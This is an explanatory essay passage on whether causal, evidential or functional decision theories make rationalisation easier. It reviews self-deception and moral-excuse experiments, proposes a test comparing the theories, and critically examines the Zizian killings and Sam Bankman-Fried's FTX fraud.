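Nobody seems to have taught people different decision theories, tempted them, and compared their excuses. But researchers have studied two excuses that resemble Nora's. In the evidential excuse, a person does something because it would be a good sign, and overlooks that this was her reason. In the causal excuse, she does something harmful because refusing would change nothing.

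### An arm in cold water

The best-known experiment on the evidential excuse resembles the smoking lesion problem. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water until they could no longer bear it. The students then heard that some people are born with a heart condition that shortens their lives, and that exercise affects these people's tolerance of cold differently from other people's. Some heard that lasting longer in the water after exercise was a sign of a long life, and the rest heard that lasting a shorter time was. After a minute on an exercise bike, they put their arms back in the water.

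Most participants changed how long they kept their arms in the cold water in whichever direction was good news about their hearts, although doing so could not affect their hearts. *Real Self-Deception* (Mele, 1998) reports that most also denied having tried to change their times. Psychologists call it diagnostic self-deception when people change their behaviour to produce a welcome sign about themselves, then treat that sign as unforced evidence.

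This looks bad for EDT, which recommends acts that would be good news. But EDT also requires a person to use everything she knows, including that she was trying to hold on. As an invented example, suppose half of all people have good hearts. Without forcing themselves, 80% of people with good hearts and 20% of people with bad hearts would last longer the second time. Now suppose some of those who would have pulled their arms out earlier force themselves to hold on.

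| How many of them force themselves | Chance of a good heart for someone who lasts longer | Chance for someone who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | 20% |
| half | 60% | 20% |
| all | 50% | (nobody is in this group) |

Lasting longer becomes weaker evidence of a good heart as more people force themselves to hold on. Someone who knows that she would have pulled out early without forcing herself has a 20% chance of a good heart however long she holds on. A careful follower of EDT would therefore gain nothing by suffering, for much the same reason as in the tickle defence.

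Some of the students seem to have reasoned this way. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) reports that a sizeable minority admitted afterwards that they had tried to influence the test, and that they were pessimistic about their hearts. The students who fooled themselves did not take into account why they had held on. EDT can't work without that fact, and most of the students got it wrong. CDT doesn't need it, because someone who imagines setting her act from outside learns nothing about her heart from it. This is a real advantage for CDT, though the evidence comes from 38 people who had never heard of either theory.

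Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the deniers believed they hadn't tried to change their times, while unconsciously believing that they had. Mele thinks the unconscious belief isn't needed to explain the result. Wanting good news could have led the students both to hold on and to believe they weren't trying, without their ever believing otherwise, even unconsciously. If he is right, an auditor who patiently questions such a person won't uncover a hidden belief that they were trying, because they never had one.

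There seems to be no direct replication of the cold-water experiment, and only roughly half of published results in the social and behavioural sciences hold up when repeated. The closest study is *Effort denial in self-deception*, by Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014). In its first experiment, women were told that their pain tolerance was a sign of how good their skin would be in future. They changed their tolerance to get the welcome sign, but their ratings of their own effort changed in the opposite direction. The same pattern appeared when people searched for hidden pictures and believed that their performance reflected their self-control.

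Fernbach and colleagues explain this by supposing that people divide their belief between two accounts of what they did, that they chose it freely and that something outside their control caused it. Since they are unsure how much each contributed, they can give more weight to the one that suits them. Few people know exactly how much of their endurance is effort and how much is physiology. Nora could do the same with her promise, crediting her good character if she helps and blaming a difficult week if she goes to the concert.

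### Vague feedback

If people need this kind of uncertainty to deceive themselves, precise information should make self-deception harder. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) tested this in four experiments in which people tracked dots as fast as they could. Some heard that speed was a sign of above-average intelligence, and others that it was a sign of below-average intelligence. Anyone who ignored what they heard would have gone equally fast either way. People adjusted their behaviour to flatter themselves when feedback on their performance was vague, but not when it gave precise values.

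Sloman and colleagues describe this self-deception using the distinction between intervening and observing, which also separates CDT from EDT. A person intervenes on her own speed but treats the result as something she merely observed. She can do this only if the situation leaves some room for either description.

This is the most direct experimental support for the idea that rationalising requires slack, but it concerns feedback on a person's own performance, not the inputs to a decision theory. It is a reasonable guess that someone who can exploit the vagueness of "quite fast" could also exploit that of "Tom thinks quite like me", but the four experiments didn't test this. They also suggest a remedy that doesn't involve changing theories. Nora would have less room to rationalise if she counted the Saturdays on which she helped people instead of telling herself "I've been helping people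 a lot lately".

Newer work gives similar but less clear evidence. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception*, asked 64 students to judge which side of a picture had more red dots. On the first of four tests, 34 of them could see the answers and scored about 14 out of 20, compared with about 8 for the others. Without feedback, the students who had seen the answers then overestimated their score on the second test by 5.5 points, although they must have known where their first score came from. Those who had not seen the answers also overestimated their score, by 3.5 points.

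Only the extra 2 points can be due to seeing the answers. By the fourth test, both groups were about 3 points too optimistic, which looks like ordinary overconfidence. In another round, when the experimenters told students twice that they had scored below average, the errors on the fourth test fell to 0.7 points for those who had seen the answers and 0.1 for the others. But everyone did the round with feedback second, so practice may have helped reduce the errors. In a second experiment, people remained more self-deceived after ambiguous bad news than after accurate bad news, as Sloman and colleagues would have expected.

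### Signals to oneself

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec begin their paper with an incident at a sherry party. A doctoral student who had produced nothing for about six years announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend laughed and told her she never would, she threw her drink in his face. She may have believed what she said and treated her own confident words as evidence for it, or she may have known the real state of her work and felt that she had to say it anyway.

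Their model allows for both. A person gets something from an act directly, and also gets good or bad news from what it reveals about her:

V(x, θ°) = u(x, θ°) + λ Σ v(θ) × p(θ | x)

Here *x* is the act, and θ is something about herself that she can't observe directly, such as whether she is capable of finishing. Its actual value is θ°. The first term, *u*, is what she gets from the act itself. In the second term, *v* is how pleased she would be to discover a given value of θ, p(θ | x) is how likely that value would seem to her after the act, and λ is how much weight she gives to such news.

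The second term looks like EDT, but Mijović-Prelec and Prelec warn against confusing the two. In EDT, a person works out her choice from beliefs she knows she has. In their model, her hidden belief θ° influences the choice, and she then has to infer the belief from the choice. The model therefore describes something that can go wrong in a person's mind, whereas EDT is a standard she might try to meet.

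If she doesn't realise that she is acting to get good news, she believes the news and feels better. If she does realise it, she discounts the news but may still be unable to stop. "I will finish on schedule" is hardly reassuring from someone who would say it anyway, but "I won't finish" would be entirely believable. The table about hearts has the same asymmetry. When half of the people force themselves, lasting longer becomes weaker evidence of a good heart, but giving up early is still just as strong evidence of a bad one. So teaching people to discount signs they produce on purpose might take away the comfort without changing the behaviour.

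Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested the model on 85 Princeton students who did not know Korean. Each student first classified 100 Korean characters as more "male-like" or more "female-like", earning two cents for each answer that matched the majority view of an earlier group. The students then went through the same characters again in random order. This time they had to guess the sex of each character before seeing it and classify it afterwards, again for two cents per correct answer. They got no feedback until the end.

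Suppose a student guesses "male" and then sees a character that she called female the first time. She can admit that she guessed wrong or decide that the character looks male after all. Changing her mind doesn't make the guess correct and probably costs her two cents, but it lets her feel that she is guessing well. To vary the value of this feeling, the experimenters offered one group a $40 bonus for the three best classifiers and the other group the same bonus for the three best guessers.

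| | Changed a classification to agree with the guess | Changed a classification to disagree with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for classifying | 18.3% of trials | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Bonus for guessing | 23.4% | 8.6% | 14.8 points |

The difference was more than twice as large when the bonus depended on the guesses. In that group, 73% of students showed a statistically significant bias, compared with 53% of the others. Having just typed "male" might influence a student's judgment a little whether or not she wants to have been right, but that can't easily explain why the bonus made the difference larger.

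The 30 most biased students were the best classifiers at first, with 66.2% correct, but fell to 62.8% in the second round. That cost them only about seven cents each, so the experiment doesn't show what people would do if deceiving themselves were expensive. Confidence rose most among students who confirmed about 65% of their guesses, while the most biased, who confirmed 76%, were no more confident than the unbiased. Perhaps they partly realised that nobody can be right three times out of four about characters in random order. An outsider could have noticed this implausible success rate by counting the confirmed guesses, without knowing what the students were thinking.

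Fear can produce a similar bias. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, by Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, reports experiments in which people were worse at recognising patterns that signalled a possible electric shock. These people were misreading evidence rather than manufacturing it, but ambiguity made their bias worse too.

### One vote or four hundred

Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment, about elections, bears on FDT as well as EDT. They told each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about who decides an election. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of old student notes, the election was imaginary, with four million supporters of each party and four million independents. In one theory, both parties' supporters turn out at equal rates and the independents decide the result. In the other, the independents split evenly, so the party that gets more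 of its own supporters to vote wins.

A single vote has the same causal effect under both theories. Under the second, though, a supporter can take her own vote as a sign that people like her are voting too, and that her side will win. Students who heard the second theory were more likely to say they would vote. Quattrone and Tversky called this the voter's illusion.

A follower of EDT might not call it an illusion. If deciding to vote raises her estimate of turnout among her party's four million supporters by a hundredth of a percentage point, she counts 400 extra votes. A follower of CDT counts only her own vote, while a follower of FDT counts those of the 400 that come from people who run the same decision function as she does.

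The experiment is weak evidence about any of this. Wikisum points out that people may not do on election day what they say they would do on a questionnaire. Some students may also have used ordinary causal reasoning but wrongly concluded that a supporter's vote counts for more when supporters decide the result. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) give another reason for caution about the idea that people readily mistake making a choice for influencing the outcome. In 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, they found that having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances. The exceptions were mostly people who already believed, wrongly, that the options differed.

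Even taken at face value, the voter's illusion isn't much of an excuse, because it led students to say they would take the trouble to vote, which many people regard as a duty. Nora, reasoning the same way, would go to her friend's flat because she would see her own reliability as a sign of Tom's. People can exaggerate their links to others to justify harm, but the students didn't do that.

### Eight mice

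People usually make the causal excuse for acts that harm others. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) reports an experiment in which 124 people each chose between saving a healthy young mouse and receiving €10 for having it gassed. They had watched a video of how the mice would die. Another 128 people made the choice in groups of eight. Each was offered the same €10, but eight mice died if even one member of the group took the money.

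People deciding in groups were significantly more likely to take the money, and all the groups' mice died. The less a person believed that her own choice would make the difference, the more likely she was to choose the money over the mice's lives. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have been gassed, so the experiment saved some of them, but participants learned this only afterwards.

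The argument was largely correct, even though it can look like rationalisation. In an earlier mouse experiment by Falk and Szech, about 46% of people deciding alone took €10 for a mouse's life. If the same share would do so in a group, the chance that all seven others refuse is 0.54⁷, or about 1.3%. Refusing then saves 8 × 0.013, or about a tenth of a mouse on average, so it costs nearly €100 per mouse, compared with €10 when deciding alone. Under CDT, someone who cares only about the mice and the money, and would give up €50 to save a mouse, should refuse the money when alone and take it in a group.

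A better test of rationalisation is whether people exaggerated how selfish the others would be, since that belief made the money easier to take. Falk and colleagues have some evidence on this from a second experiment, in which people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity for children with cancer. The main result was the same. They also asked uninvolved spectators to predict what participants would do, and the spectators' beliefs were very similar to those of the participants, who had money at stake.

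In this case, people's estimates of what their choice would cause held up under a fairly good test. They didn't need to distort those estimates, because an honest one already gave them a reason to take the money. In the cold-water experiment, by contrast, the students had to misjudge themselves before the evidence looked good. CDT may well be harder than EDT to use dishonestly and still do more damage when people use it honestly.

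EDT and FDT would make this excuse harder to use. If someone who refuses the money takes her refusal as evidence about the others, she might raise her estimate that each of them will refuse from 54% to 70%. The chance that all seven refuse is then 0.7⁷, or about 8%, and the price of saving a mouse falls to about €15, so a person willing to give up €50 for a mouse would now refuse. But she could argue herself back to 54% by deciding that the others are nothing like her.

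Falk and colleagues remark that the excuse depends on judging acts by their consequences. Someone who thinks it is simply wrong to have a mouse killed for money doesn't need to estimate what seven strangers will do. They quote Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, who went to prison over the energy company's collapse. Fastow said that if he had refused to go along, the company would have found another CFO, "but that doesn't excuse it".

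### If I don't, someone else will

In the mouse experiment, other people's choices could make one person's refusal useless. In a market, a competitor can also take the profit that person gives up. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) studied this in a preregistered experiment, reported in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*. Participants traded with each other for small gains, and their trades cancelled donations for measles vaccines.

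In one market, each person could trade only one unit, so anyone who refused reduced the total traded. In a second, each could trade three units, and refusing still made a difference. In a third, any trader could serve the whole market, so nobody could prevent a trade by refusing it. The worst trades earned almost nothing and did comparatively large harm. The share of people who tried to make them was 16% in the first market, 32% in the second and 83% in the third.

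When the experimenters filled a market with people whose earlier choices had all been close to average, and told them so, just as much harmful trading took place. This is evidence against the explanation that the least scrupulous traders take over when there is no limit on how much they can trade. So is the 83% figure, which is far more than an unscrupulous few. In another version, the experimenters used selected results from earlier sessions to make some people think that more of the others were trading, and those people traded more. This is good evidence that believing "someone else will do it" changes what people do.

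It is harder to tell whether the argument works as an honest reason or as an excuse. On average, participants rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all three markets. If the argument had convinced them, they might have rated trading as more acceptable where refusing was pointless. This suggests that many people traded while still thinking it was wrong. But the ratings measured social norms, and a trader can believe that others would disapprove while privately disagreeing with them.

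Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, also studied whether people use the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will" to justify selfish acts. Their results are consistent with the possibility that a clear social norm limits the use of this excuse. A 2017 version of the paper made the stronger claim that people didn't use the excuse at all when a norm classed the selfish act as immoral. It also reported that people were more willing to act selfishly when no such norm existed.

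This is hard to reconcile with the vaccine markets. Ziegler and colleagues asked 1,022 participants about taking €1 for oneself instead of giving €1.50 to the vaccine fund, and 841 called it inappropriate. So there was a norm, but most people broke it once they were replaceable. Perhaps the norm was too weak, or repeated trading makes people less willing to follow it. In the charity experiment by Falk and colleagues, people who went through the group version a second time chose more selfishly, while people who decided alone didn't. Bartling and Özdemir's results give defenders of fixed rules some support, but the vaccine markets suggest that people can agree with a rule and still break it.

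Unlike the traders, Nora doesn't know that anyone will replace her. The experiments suggest that if she rang some van drivers and got good news, it would correct her estimate and also make her more likely to go to the concert, even if she still thought she ought to help.

### Economics students

Since a 1993 study by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, economists have also argued over whether learning economics makes people less cooperative. If it does, that would seem to count against economic frameworks. But people who choose to study economics may differ from other students before their first lecture, so a gap between the two groups doesn't show that the lectures caused it.

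A more basic difficulty is that failing to cooperate is different from making excuses. A student who defects in a prisoner's dilemma because her textbook calls it the best response can say so openly, and anyone can check that she has read the payoffs correctly. She may be selfish, or the textbook may be wrong, but she hasn't had to distort the facts. To study rationalisation, researchers would have to test whether taking an economics course makes students more or less likely to skew uncertain estimates in their own favour.

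### An experiment that would compare the theories

None of the people in these experiments was applying CDT or EDT. The students in the cold-water experiment made a mistake that EDT, properly applied, forbids, while the people in groups of eight did what CDT might recommend even when applied honestly. The experiments also differ in their stakes and in how the researchers measured bias, so comparing their results can't show which theory is easier to abuse. Researchers would need to design an experiment to test that directly.

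Experimenters could randomly assign people to learn CDT, EDT or FDT, and have them practise until they could solve standard problems with it. Each person would then face the charity choice in a group of eight, where the donation goes through only if all eight give up the money. The experimenters would fix the value of a euro for the charity relative to a euro for oneself, so that participants could argue only about the probabilities. A follower of CDT would estimate how likely the other seven are to refuse. A follower of EDT would estimate how likely they are to refuse if she does, and a follower of FDT how many of them run the same decision function as she does. All participants would write down their estimates and reasons before choosing.

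Half of the people in each group would be players, who keep any money they take. The other half would be advisers, who get a flat fee for working out what an anonymous player should do. Because the two halves have the same facts and the same theory, the advisers show roughly what the theory recommends when the person using it has nothing to gain. Any difference between players and advisers is then a sign of self-interest. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

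| | Advisers who recommend taking the money | Players who take it | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 80% | 88% | 8 points |
| EDT | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
| FDT | 40% | 63% | 23 points |

With these results, FDT would be the easiest theory to abuse but would still lead to the fewest selfish choices. Experimenters would need to measure both the shifts and the number of selfish choices to see this. They should separately count any players who take the money and ignore their own calculations, since a person who openly disregards a theory isn't rationalising with it.

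Next, auditors would read the written reasoning, guess whether a player or an adviser wrote it, and earn money for each correct guess. Random guesses would be right half of the time. If the auditors were right about 70% of the causal calculations but only 55% of the functional ones, that would support the claim that outsiders can catch causal excuses more easily. The vocabulary would reveal which theory was used, but the experimenters could teach half of the auditors the theory they were checking. If the trained auditors did equally well with all three theories, the advantage of causal reasoning would come from its familiarity.

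The work on vague feedback suggests another variation, in which the experimenters give half the people in each group a table of past results and a fixed rule for turning it into the estimate they need. If this shrank the shift for FDT to the size of the shift for CDT, people who like FDT could reasonably conclude that they need better tables rather than a different theory.

Such an experiment would need about 350 people in each of the six groups of players and advisers, or 2,100 in total, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between two shifts. The fixed tables would double that. The results would apply to people who learned a theory that morning and stood to gain €10, whereas someone who has used a theory for years knows far more ways to rationalise with it.

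The experimenters would probably also have a favourite theory. They could train its followers a little better, or choose a problem where its inputs are easy to estimate. Supporters of each theory should therefore write their own training materials, and they should all agree on the problem and the analysis before anyone sees the data. Otherwise the argument could end up like the one over the 71 immigration teams.

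## Two disputed cases: the Zizians and Sam Bankman-Fried

Without such an experiment, people who argue about whether decision theories are dangerous often point to real disasters. One is a series of killings that authorities link to the Zizians, a small group with an unusual view of timeless decision theory, the predecessor of FDT. Another is the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he wanted to maximise expected value. In each case, some people think a theory caused the harm, and others think the theory was an excuse or had little to do with what happened.

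### Six deaths

The Zizians are a loose group of about ten people. Outsiders named them after Ziz LaSota, a blogger who came to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 to study the dangers of AI. Authorities link the group to six deaths, including those of two people on its own side.

- In 2022, Suri Dao, Alexander Leatham and Emma Borhanian were facing eviction from a lot in Vallejo, California, where they lived in converted trucks. Prosecutors say that two days before the sheriff was due to evict them, they attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, with knives and a sword. Lind shot Borhanian dead and wounded Leatham. According to Courthouse News' *Judge continues trial of two radical ‘Zizian’ followers for attempted murder* (2025), prosecutors charged Dao and Leatham with attempted murder, and also with murder, on the theory that they were responsible for Borhanian's death. WHYY's *A year after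 border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reports that the court has postponed their trial several times.
- On New Year's Eve 2022, someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko in their home in Pennsylvania. Prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with both murders in June 2026, as Keays (2026), in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*, reports. The prosecutor said he was certain that she was in the house and arranged the killings, but he didn't know who had helped her. She had denied murdering them in a letter to the media the year before.
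- On 17 January 2025, someone killed Lind, who was 82 and due to testify against Dao and Leatham. Prosecutors say that Maximilian Snyder did it to stop him testifying. Snyder pleaded not guilty, according to Hopkins.
- Three days later, David Maland, a border patrol agent, died in a shootout after stopping a car that Teresa Youngblut was driving in Vermont. Her companion, Ophelia Bauckholt, also died. Youngblut could face the death penalty. In September 2026 the judge held the first hearing in more than a year and said she would supervise the slow exchange of evidence herself, according to Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*. Youngblut's lawyers dispute the official account of the shooting, as Keays (2026), in *‘Substantial concerns’*, describes.

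Fenton (2026) reports in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution* that LaSota faces a federal gun case in Maryland and will represent herself. Courthouse News reported in spring 2025 that nobody had charged her with any of the killings.

The defendants were still awaiting trial in the latest report on each case, so any account of their motives assumes facts that prosecutors still had to prove.

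### A duty to escalate

Yudkowsky published timeless decision theory in 2010. Like FDT, it takes account of how other people predict an agent's choices. The Zizians concluded from this that an agent should always escalate when threatened, even when doing so makes her present situation much worse. They reasoned that others won't threaten her if they can predict that she will fight back whatever the consequences, but that if she gives in even once, she is the kind of person they can threaten.

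In a 2025 magazine essay, *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan concludes that this belief was the real reason for the violence. Brennan interviewed ten people connected to several troubled groups on the edge of the rationalist community, which formed around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking. Academics who study such groups often treat their beliefs as rationalisations and look for real causes such as isolation, lack of sleep or a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees rejected that explanation for their own groups.

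Brennan also rejects it for the Zizians, for two reasons. Members had argued seriously for their version of decision theory for years before anyone used a weapon. And Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so she had little opportunity to control him in person.

These observations are useful but don't justify much confidence. Brennan warns that everything in the essay about the Zizians is "inherently speculative", because the group has no former members and its current members tend to cut themselves off from old friends. A few lines later, Brennan calls the evidence about their motives unequivocal, which is hard to reconcile with that warning. Brennan also belongs to the rationalist community and knows many of the interviewees personally, which probably made them more candid but may have influenced which explanations seemed natural.

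### Where the inference breaks

FDT does support refusing some threats. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with a program that she can't stop once it is running. It will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim pays her $1,000. She predicts her victims perfectly and starts the program only if she expects them to pay. A follower of CDT who receives the threat pays, because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. A follower of FDT would refuse, so the blackmailer doesn't start the program.

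This argument does not imply a duty to escalate. The follower of FDT only declines to send money, and the argument gives her no reason to attack the blackmailer.

The argument also requires an extremely accurate predictor. Suppose the blackmailer predicts both kinds of victim correctly with probability *a*. Someone who would pay expects to lose *a* × $1,000, and someone who would refuse expects to lose (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000. Refusing is the better policy only if *a* is above 99.9%. The hitchhiker in the desert needed a driver who was barely better than chance, because she had much less to lose by keeping her word than by being left behind. A person who fights every threat, by contrast, suffers a huge loss whenever someone misjudges her, in order to avoid smaller losses.

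Landlords and police officers don't predict people anywhere near that well. They may not even know that the person in front of them has a policy about threats, in which case the policy can't deter them. If a tenant is likely to fight an eviction, courts are more likely to send extra officers than to abandon it. If her willingness to fight doesn't make threats less likely, fighting still does harm, without the benefits that were supposed to justify it.

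Reading FDT as "always escalate" gives even worse results when the other side reasons in the same way. Suppose two people in a dispute each lose 5 if both back down and 100 if both escalate. A follower of FDT who runs the same decision function as her opponent backs down, for the same reason that she cooperates with her twin. If both always escalate, they lose 100 each.

Finally, the theory doesn't define what counts as a threat, so the person applying it has to decide. A blackmailer's letter clearly counts. An eviction notice, a traffic stop or a witness preparing to testify might seem like a threat to a frightened or angry person, but all three are also ordinary parts of how the law works. Whether someone gets hurt here depends on how that person classifies them.

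Defenders of FDT can therefore say that the Zizians misapplied it. They sometimes add that ordinary people already keep promises and resist bullies for roughly the reasons given in the theory, so anyone who derives radically different behaviour from it has probably made a mistake. Critics answer that the same defence could excuse any theory from blame for any disaster. If people sometimes misread abstract theories, and this leads to worse mistakes than following habit and example, that is a reason to prefer habit and example. The critics have a point about safety, even though the steps above show that the Zizians' inference was bad.

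CDT might have discouraged the attack, since it judges acts by their effects, and the harms of attacking a landlord are easy to see while the benefits are hard to find. But a follower of CDT can also talk herself into escalating by arguing that if she backs down now, people will hear about it and push her harder next time. Governments have defended wars in much the same way, by appealing to their credibility. The causal version of the argument is easier to challenge because an outsider could look for evidence that later opponents would have noticed, though people who badly want to fight may not wait to find out.

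### Double or nothing

The facts about Bankman-Fried are much better established. FTX collapsed in November 2022, after his trading firm, Alameda Research, had used billions of dollars of FTX customers' money. At his trial a year later, Bankman-Fried said he had made mistakes but had not committed fraud. The jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. In November 2025 his lawyers told an appeals court that the trial had been unfair.

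Some of the evidence about his reasoning comes from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been his girlfriend. She testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought that attempts to justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" within utilitarianism didn't work. She said he thought the only rule that mattered was to do whatever would maximise utility. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a lighter sentence, so she had an interest in helping the prosecution. But her account fits what he had said in public.

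In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth's value, by creating a second Earth elsewhere, and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would take it, provided the new Earth was as valuable as the old one. Cowen asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, until nothing was left. Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead end up with something enormously valuable.

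Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. The chance that anything survives n rounds is 0.51ⁿ.

| Rounds | Chance that anything survives | How much there is if it does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After ten rounds, the expected value is 22% higher than at the start, but there is a 99.88% chance that everything is gone. The expected value comes entirely from the roughly one case in 840 in which there are 1,024 Earths.

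CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend the same thing here, because nobody is predicting the player and no copy of her is playing elsewhere. The recommendation depends on how she values the outcomes. If twice as much is always twice as good, all three theories recommend that she keep playing. If she is betting money and her utility rises with the logarithm of her wealth, so that each doubling is worth the same to her, she would stake 2% of her wealth each time and never all of it. Bankman-Fried wrote in 2020 that his utility was closer to linear than logarithmic, since he planned to give most of his money away.

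So we can learn little from the case about whether causal theories are safer than the others, but it does show that someone can put dangerous values into an ordinary expected-value calculation and get the arithmetic right. Some of Brennan's interviewees had similar worries about consequentialism in other groups. One said that "'something, something dead babies' justifies an awful lot".

### A bad bet even on his own terms

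Many critics think the fraud was a mistake even for someone with linear utility. FTX was a successful business, and Alameda was smaller and weaker. Suppose, for illustration, that the exchange is worth $30 billion and the trading firm $10 billion. If the owner lets the trading firm fail, he keeps $30 billion. If he secretly props it up with customers' money, he keeps $40 billion if that works and loses both companies if it doesn't. Propping it up has a higher expected value only if it is more than 75% likely to work.

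That leaves out the harm to everyone else. A utilitarian has to count the customers' losses and the damage to the charities and causes that depended on him. If those come to $20 billion, he needs more than an 83% chance of success. The risk of collapse also builds up over time. With only a 10% chance of collapse each year, a fraud has a 73% chance of lasting three years, which is too low even if he ignores the harm to others.

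Someone could defend the fraud by choosing different figures. If Bankman-Fried was 95% sure it would work, the calculation favours it. Cowen gave him the 51%, but he had to estimate the chance of getting caught himself, and motivated reasoning could have affected that estimate. Kaplan said at the sentencing that Bankman-Fried had made a very bad bet about the likelihood of being caught.

The calculation also changes over time. By the summer of 2022, lenders were demanding their money back and Alameda had already used customers' deposits. Admitting this might have destroyed both Alameda and FTX, so someone who considered only the choices still open to him could have concluded that hiding the loss was better than confessing. The critics' argument is strongest against the initial decision to take the money.

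The outcome can't settle whether the bet was bad. The lawyers handling the bankruptcy later recovered enough to repay most customers what their accounts were worth on the day FTX failed, partly because some of its investments had risen in value. This didn't sway Kaplan, who compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas, wins, and asks for a shorter sentence because he can pay it back.

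The written records did little to restrain anyone while the fraud was going on. Ellison testified that in June 2022 she prepared seven versions of Alameda's balance sheet for a lender, and that Bankman-Fried chose to send one that concealed the firm's borrowing from FTX. Defenders of economic frameworks can fairly reply that this was plain deception, and that investigators later proved it from the same files. But an audit protects people in time only if the person being audited provides accurate records.

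### Theory as cause or theory as cover

The Zizians and Bankman-Fried may have believed a theory, worked out what it required, and done it. Or they may have wanted to act for ordinary reasons, such as anger, fear, ambition or the wish to save a failing company, and used the theory to justify it. Nora looked for a theory only after someone offered her a ticket, so she was rationalising. In the other two cases, it makes sense to start by checking whether the theory or the motive came first.

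The Zizians' belief came first, if Brennan is right that they defended it for years before the violence. Bankman-Fried's belief also came early. In 2012, seven years before he founded FTX, he described himself on a blog as an act utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham. He was still a student. His best-known remarks about risk, including his acceptance of Cowen's bet, are weaker evidence that his belief came first. Prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019, so he already had something to justify when he accepted the bet.

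Someone who adopted a theory early may still use it as cover, holding it for years and invoking it only when it suits her. The same temperament may also attract someone to an extreme theory and lead her to do extreme things. The theory would then be a sign of trouble but not its cause, like smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Brennan gives some reason to take this second possibility seriously. The essays that founded the rationalist community seemed to promise that better thinking could solve all of a reader's problems, which appealed most to people with severe problems.

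Better evidence would come from occasions when the theory recommended something the person didn't want to do. If someone who believes in escalation escalates even when she is tired, has nothing to gain and would rather let the matter drop, the belief is probably influencing her. If she escalates only against people she already hates, it probably isn't. The alleged attack on Lind doesn't show whether the theory had any influence, because he was about to have his tenants evicted, which could lead people who had never heard of decision theory to attack him. The same is true of his killing, if prosecutors are right that the aim was to silence a witness.

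For Bankman-Fried, one could ask whether he ever gave up something he wanted because its expected value was too low, or whether he only noticed expected value when it favoured a larger bet. Notes he made before each decision would be better evidence than interviews he gave afterwards. If he had written down a probability that the fraud would fail, and changed course when it rose, that would suggest he was following the calculation. If the probability fell each time he needed more money, it would look like Nora's 95%.

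Bankman-Fried's later comments are hard to interpret. Days after FTX collapsed, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front, and he said that a lot of it had. He may have meant that he used utilitarianism as cover for what he did. But a few months earlier he had told Piper that people shouldn't do wrong for the sake of a greater good, so he may instead have meant that he was a sincere utilitarian who only pretended to respect moral rules.

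A third possibility, between these two readings, is that a theory might give someone no new goal but remove whatever would have stopped her from pursuing an old one. Bankman-Fried didn't need utilitarianism to want his companies to survive. But if Ellison's testimony is accurate, he had already argued himself out of the rules against lying and stealing, which might otherwise have stopped him from taking the money. People who favour fixed rules because they distrust convenient conclusions can reasonably treat this as an example of what they fear. Still, most thieves and liars break those rules without ever rejecting them, so he might have taken the money even if he had still accepted them.

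### No comparison group

We know about these two cases because they ended badly. Journalists rarely write about people who study FDT or hold utilitarian views and harm no one. To find out whether a theory makes serious harm more likely, researchers would need to include the believers who do no harm, and compare how often believers and similar non-believers cause it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5,000 people take FDT or its relatives seriously and ten of them, or one in 500, commit serious violence. If the rate is the same among equally young, isolated and troubled people who have never heard of FDT, the theory has not added to the risk. And if the ten know one another and read the same blog, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

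A single case can still refute a general claim. FTX shows that being skilled with expected value and working with financial figures every day don't reliably keep a person honest. If Brennan is right about the Zizians, their case shows that thinking in terms of policies can make someone more willing to do visible harm. They seem to have fixed on one policy and stopped checking its results. Neither case shows how often such failures happen, or whether they would happen less often under another theory.

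Brennan makes one rough comparison between groups that came out of the same community and shared many of its ideas. Groups that spent their time on practical work, such as programming or building something, tended to do well, while those that spent it on very long conversations about one another's minds tended to do badly. Similarly, within Leverage Research, a team developing a cryptocurrency functioned better than teams whose members questioned each other for hours about their hidden motives. Brennan's explanation is that people with an outside goal find out when they are wrong.

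If so, regular contact with results may matter more than which theory people hold. But this is an impression from ten interviews, and more stable people may have chosen the practical projects. FTX also fits the idea poorly, because Bankman-Fried constantly got new results from the markets, and for years rising prices seemed to confirm his judgment.
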